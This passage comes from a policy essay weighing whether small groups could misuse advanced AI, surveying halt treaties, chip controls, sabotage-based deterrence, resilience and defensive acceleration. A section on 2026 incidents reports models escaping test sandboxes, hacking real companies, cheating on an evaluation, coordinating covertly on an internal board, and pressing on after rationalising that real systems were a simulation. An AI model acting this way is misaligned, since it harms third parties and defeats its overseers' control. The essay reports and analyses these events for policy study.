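3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

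Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes several ways a technology could be a black ball. In a Type-1 vulnerability, the technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each use can do more harm. If five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

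The "mad scientist" threat model amounts to the claim that AI will create what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. He puts a race between leading developers in a different category, in which powerful actors with ordinary motives have strong incentives to do something dangerous. A deal between a few companies or governments might end such a race, but it would not bind a lone fanatic.

### Why Bostrom turns to surveillance

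Bostrom thinks that giving up technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but this mostly buys time. Threats of punishment do not deter people who do not mind being caught.

Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would help only modestly. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so nobody knows how many willing users it would take to devastate civilisation. Bostrom treats each tenfold range for that number as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users covers only about 0.3 of a tenfold range on a logarithmic scale, so if the uncertainty spans three to six such ranges, it lowers the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points. This fits Bostrom's own rough figure of 5 or 10 per cent.

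The remaining option is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom sketches an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. At that assumed future price, the total for the population of the time would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

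Bostrom also wants global governance strong enough to make every state monitor its citizens, because if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused would endanger everyone. Governments would have to build the system before they knew which threat it was meant to stop, since warning might come only days or hours before an attack. Bostrom leaves open whether the protection would be worth the danger of tyranny.

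Bostrom also mentions an easier approach, restricting access to materials and equipment. This fails in his "easy nukes" scenario, where people can make a nuclear bomb from common materials such as glass and batteries, but advanced AI chips are not so widely available. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. Anyone who wants to train a powerful model from scratch therefore still needs equipment that, like uranium, is hard to get. Governments might be able to monitor the chips instead of the people.

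### From friendly AI to a halt

MIRI once planned to build the first friendly AI, but now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. According to its 2024 strategy update, its research from 2013 was on the basic theory of goal-directed systems, and between 2017 and 2020 it shifted to alignment work that involved more engineering. After several years of reconsidering, it put policy and communications first. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) attributes this change to staff becoming more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. In the earlier comparison of probabilities, this means they had lowered *p*, the chance of survival if a careful team goes ahead, and raised *q*, the chance if it holds back.

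MIRI's communications strategy is meant to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda, recommends that governments coordinate on a global "Off Switch" and then halt dangerous development. It also considers a project in which the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere. This is much like the old plan of building a friendly AI first, with a government in place of the small team. The agenda concludes that some of the project's problems look hard enough to make the attempt unacceptably dangerous.

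### The proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of the treaty that a halt would need. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The main limits are on training compute and the size of chip clusters, measured against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

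| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² FLOP, but below the bans | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the upper limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, to leave some room for better training methods.

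The cluster limit makes the training limit enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. So somebody with the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites could do plenty of small-scale work, but would need years to train a banned model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists.

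Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Developers doing a training run in the monitored range would have to hand over their code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing.

Limits on compute would become useless if researchers kept finding ways to build equally capable AI with less of it, so the draft also restricts research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think governments could monitor the research because few people are essential to it. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Governments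 would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have to give access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand by the coalition's leaders.

Coalition members would first impose sanctions on a government or group that went ahead anyway. They could then move to sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Yudkowsky had made the same point more bluntly in *Time* magazine in March 2023, writing that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states should enforce an international ban, but many readers were shocked, and some took it as a call for violence by individuals. Most serious treaties rest on some threat of force, though few of their supporters say so this publicly.

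### What a halt would do about a small group

Airstrikes are not much use against a few racks of chips in an office building in a friendly city. The first difficulty would be finding them. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their own limit of 16 chips is well inside the difficult range.

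The agreement also wouldn't take existing open-weight models away from anyone. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and people have downloaded many of them. Scher and colleagues say it's feasible to prevent large modifications to these models, but not to stop people from using them.

The halt would help mainly by limiting how capable the models available to take can become. If no developer may train anything stronger, a group that relies on other people's models stays at roughly its current level of capability. This is a considerable benefit, and it doesn't depend on finding every such group.

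A halt does not protect against a small group that finds its own method and needs little compute. Scher and colleagues concede that such work might involve only a few people and ordinary computers, and that the agreement would fail if the work succeeded. They believed their proposal would be enough if governments adopted it in late 2025, but they saw no political will to do so at the time and warned that delay could undermine it.

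### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks the more modest question of whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they one day decided to. Barnett also works at MIRI and takes the draft agreement as his model, so his paper develops the same position and is not independent support for it.

He mainly argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining use. Governments can hope to watch the places where people train frontier models, because training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. But a few chips are enough to run one, so governments would have to watch every small cluster in the world to control use.

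Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also creates many copies, since developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save its state. Even a government that truthfully reported ordering a deletion might fail to convince its rivals.

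Barnett therefore wants to prevent the training of any "catastrophically dangerous" model. The term covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could greatly help to develop such a model, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A model that is good at AI research but otherwise harmless would count.

He sorts the ways of losing control into four groups and judges how reversible each would be.

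| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Ways to defeat the monitoring of known chips |
| Weaker training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including ones that make models more capable by running them for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
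| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and spread without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; a world with more rival powers, or a war between the United States and China | Lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

Everything Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involves knowledge or software, which people can copy for almost nothing. He classes most of the political obstacles as reversible, which seems right in principle, though they can still last longer than the time available. His list matters for small actors because releasing the weights of a dangerous model, the most irreversible thing a large developer can do, gives a small group the model it lacks.

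He makes five recommendations short of a halt. Governments should find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They should keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and fund research into monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use. They should also require developers to report what their models can do, with protection for whistleblowers. The United States and China should start sharing information, such as the locations of large data centres.

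One detail of the first recommendation would affect small actors most. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and instead offering them internet access to chips in large data centres. Malicious customers would then have to work on machines owned by someone else. Honest customers would lose some independence and privacy but could still do their work.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This argument is reasonable for cheap measures, such as keeping records of chips, but weaker for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty means that it could already be too late or that there could be ten years left.

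### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a halt is unrealistic. Armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a halt, and a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper also rejects a national project to build superintelligence first, because rivals would see the facility on satellite images and have strong reason to attack it before the project succeeded.

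Hendrycks and colleagues base their own proposal on this threat of attack. They argue that if one state races towards a decisive lead in AI, its rivals face ruin whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it, so they will sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with espionage and covert tampering with training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. Because states know this, none should expect to win such a race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists in outline. To stabilise it, they propose that states agree in advance which actions call for which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless chatbot service by mistake.

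Deterrence of this kind works only on actors who can be identified and have something to lose. A state has territory, an economy and large data centres that rivals can watch. A hidden group may have none of these, and some of the people in the apocalyptic residual would not care about retaliation. An intelligence agency that finds the group can raid or sabotage it, but that is ordinary police work rather than deterrence.

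Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They say that their deterrence requires dangerous AI to be in the hands of rational actors, and they give rogue actors a separate chapter on nonproliferation. It has three parts:

- **Chips.** Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and would report every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips are where the records say. Chips could also verify their own location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country.
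- **Weights.** Developers and governments would protect the weights of the most capable models from theft, and would not release those that could help to make weapons of mass destruction.
- **Access.** Companies would build safeguards into their models and check who their customers are, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen requests for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. That is a good reason to expect that a group with few chips can't train a strong model. It is much less relevant to a group that obtains a finished one, so the other two parts matter at least as much. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is more confident than the draft treaty supports.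 Their claim is plausible for the enormous sites that states would build, but small clusters look like ordinary office equipment.

Deterring states could still affect small groups indirectly. A government that fears sabotage has a reason not to shelter a reckless laboratory. If the major powers deterred each other from building the most dangerous systems, there would be fewer such systems to steal. But the threat of sabotage might push projects into secrecy, which would make it harder to tell who has which systems.

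Although the two camps criticise each other, their plans overlap. Scher and colleagues agree that a treaty without verification or force would fail, and most of their draft covers how to provide both. Both plans need governments to know where the chips are, and both resort to attacks on data centres if all else fails.

### What present law covers

No government has adopted anything like these plans. The main AI laws that use compute thresholds set them much higher, and they mostly require developers to provide information and take precautions instead of forbidding training.

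The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model's capabilities comparable.

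California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish certain information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold, and amendments have brought it close to California's law.

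The sixteen H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored would take about 20 years to reach the European threshold and 200 years to reach the American one. Reaching them in three months would take roughly 1,300 and 13,000 H100s respectively. Those chips would cost about $40 million and $400 million at 2025 prices, though renting them would be much cheaper. A start-up with a few hundred chips can therefore train models from scratch without reaching any of these thresholds, and the models it can train this way will become more capable as methods improve.

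Small groups that modify someone else's model mostly fall outside these rules too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model at the European threshold, this means more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than it takes to stop a model from refusing requests. California's law counts later training towards a model's total compute, but it is less clear how the law applies to someone who slightly alters a model already above the threshold. Even if the law required a group planning mass murder to publish a transparency report, the group would be unlikely to comply.

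People who only run a finished model fall outside these thresholds, but they are still subject to ordinary criminal law on weapons and hacking, and to whatever safeguards the developer built into the model.

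## The case against planning around the lone builder

Plans to build a friendly AI first and plans to control chips both give a lot of weight to the risk that a small group gets hold of something terrible. Many people who take AI risk seriously think planning around this risk is a mistake. Some expect large developers or governments to cause a disaster first, because they have the most powerful systems. Others care less about who attacks than about how well society can protect itself, since a vaccine works equally well whether a lone fanatic or an army releases the pathogen.

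### Hanson's doubts about the small project

The economist Robin Hanson argued that no small project was likely to outpace the rest of the world. He debated this with Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor reading the business plan of UberTool, a company with a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. UberTool may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

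The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled to the future and seen modern software. He argued that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

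Hanson expected the same of AI. If AI systems improve mostly by accumulating knowledge and skills, and developers share standards that let them trade these, the industry could grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. To do so, a lone project would need a series of deep insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was far too little. An AI that started at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match the world's population, which he put at roughly ten billion.

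Yudkowsky thought the Engelbart comparison failed because the team's tools did too little to help it make the next ones. An AI that redesigned itself would get much more out of each improvement. He also denied that the AI would have to match everybody by thinking alone. Once it could improve itself, he guessed, a hundredfold to millionfold increase would be enough for it to develop nanotechnology, which would close the remaining gap.

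Eighteen years later, Hanson looks wrong about how people would build AI but mostly right about who would build it. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, and dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models got most of their abilities in roughly that way. However, their data is an enormous store of human writing, which fits Hanson's claim that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. The leading systems come from large companies that borrow heavily from one another, and no small team has pulled far ahead of them. This doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky expected the jump only when an AI could keep improving itself with little help.

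Hanson accepted that one competitor sometimes wins everything. For example, the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other. Farming and industry spread more evenly, which he attributed mainly to leaks of information. He therefore advised anyone who feared a single dominant AI to encourage leaks and shared standards. This advice is awkward for anyone worried about a mad scientist, because the same leaks would give small groups the leaders' methods.

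For ordinary AI risks, he preferred liability. Just as people should keep a pit bull only if they can pay for the harm it might do, AI developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they can pay for plausible damage. Insurers would then insist on tests and slow down risky projects. This could work well for an identifiable company with assets, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

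Hanson also warned that a plan to build an AI to take over the world would look like an act of war to most people who thought it could succeed, however benevolent the AI's values. He conceded that Yudkowsky should go ahead if he was sure. But he pointed out that if most people shared Yudkowsky's view of the danger, governments would probably regulate AI as strictly as nuclear weapons, and a small team would have much less need to act alone.

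### Villains and missing trends

In a post on what he called the bad guy bias, Hanson quoted an article by the journalist Shankar Vedantam on experiments showing that people judge a tragedy to be worse when a person caused it deliberately. Countries therefore give more attention and money to attacks than to diseases that kill far more people. Hanson expected the same bias to make people who think about the future worry too much about evil intentions and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when he wanted them to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong by default.

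The bias is a reason to distrust the vividness of the mad scientist, but it isn't evidence of how likely one is. Past deaths are also a poor guide to an event that would happen only once.

Hanson made a more direct objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had never seen a data series showing that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, though many people in technology say they can. He added a remark by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. Sandberg had looked at an index of weapon lethality, which rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

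A reader replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. This is a good answer for AI, because an index based on build cost would miss anyone who copies a finished model.

Hanson was also worried about making policy from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and it is very hard to weigh the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent against those it would cause. He thought Bostrom had spent too little time on the disasters that more government would cause. He did not deny that a vulnerable world was possible, and he wanted governments to become more competent in general so that strengthening them would bring the benefits with less danger.

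### The incidents of 2026

Much better evidence emerged in 2026 for the view that large developers are the nearer danger. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Fortune (2026), two of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. OpenAI later found that the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge.

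Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a target computer and retrieving hidden text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

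The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the record, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, because it shared the fictional target's name.

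Anthropic blamed recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let the model continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic stressed that the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise, didn't coordinate with other copies and didn't try to hide what they had done. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

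Other companies had similar accidents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes Meta's explanation that a testing firm, Irregular, had mistakenly given the model internet access. Irregular was also testing the Gemini models that broke into three companies' servers in May, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google did not make this public for months, according to *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026). A smaller firm's carelessness therefore contributed to both accidents, but it was dangerous only because the firm was running a leading company's model.

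*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

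Mills's sources are anonymous and can't show how common these fears are. But nobody suggests that a group with a few hundred chips has anything comparable, so for now the systems that are hardest to control are inside a few large companies. If those companies keep their best models to themselves, less information will leak, and by Hanson's own reasoning one of them is more likely to get far ahead.

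The incidents are weaker evidence that small actors are safe. None was a catastrophe. Large companies keep records that let them find such accidents, and Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A small developer might never notice an accident, and a criminal group would not publish a report. The Claude models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. Someone who stole such a model, or removed the safeguards from an open one, would be running it without safeguards on purpose.

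States have already carried out the sort of attack that people fear from terrorists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites state cyberattacks that cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities and damaged Iran's nuclear programme, all without AI. It adds that small groups may be more willing than states to attack essential services, because they are less accountable and have less fear of retaliation. The worry about AI is that it would give such groups similar means.

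### What the leaders build first

The usual reply to Hanson's side is that small actors eventually obtain whatever the leaders build. In 2026 some of them were already using AI agents well. Google's investigators described an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to collect thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents fixed technical problems without an operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. The people behind these operations used a commercial service, though, so the company could see what they were doing and cut them off.

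In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, points out that the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She thinks it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a good gaming chip in a laptop.

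Export controls on chips can reduce the number of countries able to train the most advanced models, because those will always need a lot of chips. But a terrorist doesn't need the most advanced model. If a model is skilled enough to help a novice attack a power grid, governments have to restrict models with that level of skill for ever, even though more people can build them each year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because soil contains traces of uranium.

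### Buying time to adapt

Toner accepts most of the argument for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. She agrees that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people would try them, that society is not ready and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. She disagrees only that the answer is to restrict access indefinitely.

Toner proposes that governments treat the delay between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Electricity companies could change their security practices, software makers could use the best models to find and repair flaws, and health agencies could improve disease monitoring. Toner says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the examples to show the scale of work needed.

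Testing how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks makes the buffer start sooner by giving earlier warning, and delaying the release of open models makes it end later. Toner therefore supports some restrictions on access, as long as people use the extra time to build defences.

Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to a small group of trusted organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. They could look for weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. But these organisations are among the best-defended in the world, and a small hospital would have gained only indirectly, through safer software.

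Toner acknowledges that her plan could fail. If AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about humanity's chances. Someone might also discover a method that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She does not apply her argument to an AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore leaves out the version of the mad scientist threat that worried Yudkowsky most.

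### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way of working out what to do with the time. They describe the path from an AI system to a disaster in five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads to various users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most proposals for advanced AI try to change the first two steps, for example by limiting what developers train or release. Bernardi and colleagues call everything that acts on the later steps adaptation, and they divide it into three types:

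- **Avoidance** makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, for instance by limiting access to things an attacker needs or by threatening punishment.
- **Defence** reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm it does at first.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after that.

If a terrorist group used AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would include international cooperation to find and prosecute the group. Patching the grid's software would be defence, and backup generators in hospitals would be a remedy. All three apply whether the group trained its model, stole it or downloaded it.

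They borrow the idea from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway. They expect to need adaptation because of the same fall in costs that Toner describes. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early large language model, needed at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs kept falling, restrictions would have to cover more and more people, eventually perhaps private citizens. Restrictions would also stop useful work. For example, keeping knowledge of viruses out of a model so that it can't help terrorists would also prevent it from helping doctors.

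### DNA screening as an example

Toner and several other writers mention companies that make DNA from genetic sequences sent in by researchers and post it to them. These companies can check whether an order matches part of a known dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason for wanting it. Bernardi and colleagues include these checks in their framework, alongside other protections against someone who uses AI to help cause a pandemic.

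| Step | What happens | What society can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | Someone with an AI's help tries to obtain a pathogen | Avoid: screen DNA orders and customers, track dangerous materials, prosecute attempts |
| Initial harm | The pathogen infects people | Defend: develop vaccines that work on whole families of viruses, stockpile protective equipment |
| Wider damage | The outbreak spreads | Remedy: detect it early, produce treatments and vaccines quickly |

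Screening is useful because an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. It also works the same way whether the instructions came from an AI, a textbook or a colleague, and the company doing the screening doesn't have to know anything about AI.

But screening works well only if nearly every company takes part, including those in other countries. Screening costs money, so a company that does it voluntarily is at a disadvantage. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed this by telling agencies that fund life sciences research to make their grantees buy only from companies that screened. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a protection based on ordinary policy can be lost when the presidency changes hands.

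The table also shows why several layers are appealing. If each of the three independently halved the expected harm, together they would reduce it to an eighth. That would be a great success against most dangers, but an eighth of the original risk might still be far too much if a single failure could kill most of humanity. The layers also may not be independent, since an attacker skilled enough to get past one could have planned for the next.

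Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on what developers build and release, and don't claim it is enough by itself. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were well known, and that some harms from AI could become permanent before anyone responds. One of their examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which they say could end in an existential catastrophe. Their suggested remedy, taking power away from the harmful AIs, would work only if people were still able to do it.

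### Resilience as ordinary policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case against restrictions in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) and reject treating it as a separate species. They expect it to transform society over decades, because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work. A slide from Narayanan's talk of the same name sums up their position on catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

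In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption of AI doesn't protect against attackers, because someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do, and on how much society invests in resilience (its ability to withstand harm and recover).

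They think nonproliferation would require increasing government power while providing less and less protection. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government serious about restricting access would have to control open models, then paid access to commercial ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. (Toner's figure of a couple of years is for a capability to run on a laptop, which takes longer.) The burden would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. The next powerful technology would raise the same demands, whereas nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years. If one cheaper training method could defeat the controls, a society that had relied on them would be badly unprepared.

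Critics' main precedent is computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and software became safer. The United States also tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

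These examples are encouraging, but they don't show that every technology will favour defenders. Nobody can update people's immune systems in hours, the way a company can send out a software update. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions change slowly also counts against their remedy, because a hospital may take years to replace its old computers, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it appears.

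The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the broader theory, including its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Recent advances support the critics on the speed of progress. For example, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. These advances are weaker evidence of how soon a water company will fix its security.

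Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, as early computer worms did, and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that limiting access to the best models might help in the short run. They also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. If the government doesn't improve, they expect it to be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

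### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change which technologies arrive first. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, software mathematically proven to be secure, and tools that help the public judge what is true online. Bernardi and colleagues cite the essay when they recommend that governments encourage companies to develop defensive AI and give people access to it.

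Buterin's reasons are partly political. He thinks people are freer where defence is easy, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example. A friendly AI with lasting authority or a world government with cameras everywhere might stop a mad scientist, but everyone would then depend on whoever controlled it. Air filters and secure software protect people without giving anyone that power. He therefore puts more emphasis than Toner does on spreading the defences widely and leaving no one in charge of them all.

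Someone still has to pay for these defences. Cleaner air protects everybody in a building, including those who contributed nothing, so private buyers will tend to spend too little on it. Many tools can also be used for attack as well as defence. A program that finds flaws in software is defensive only if the owner fixes them before an attacker exploits them.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that if superintelligence was only a few years away, speeding up defence would not be enough and people would also have to slow down the most dangerous work. He preferred to start with legal liability. In case that proved too weak, he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The cut would apply to industrial-scale hardware, so it could stop the largest developers but not someone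 running an existing model on a home computer. Buterin would still rely on defences against that person.

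## Could a small group obtain a dangerous system?

Someone with a home computer can threaten civilisation only if a dangerous enough model can run on it. The argument's second premise is that dangerous systems will get cheaper until small actors can afford them. Nobody seriously disputes that AI of a given quality gets cheaper, but people disagree about how fast, and about whether a small group could ever have a system that the rest of the world hasn't already adapted to.

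### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Chips do more calculation per dollar over time, and better methods need less calculation for the same result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two into one measure of how much performance a sum of money buys. The cost of training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

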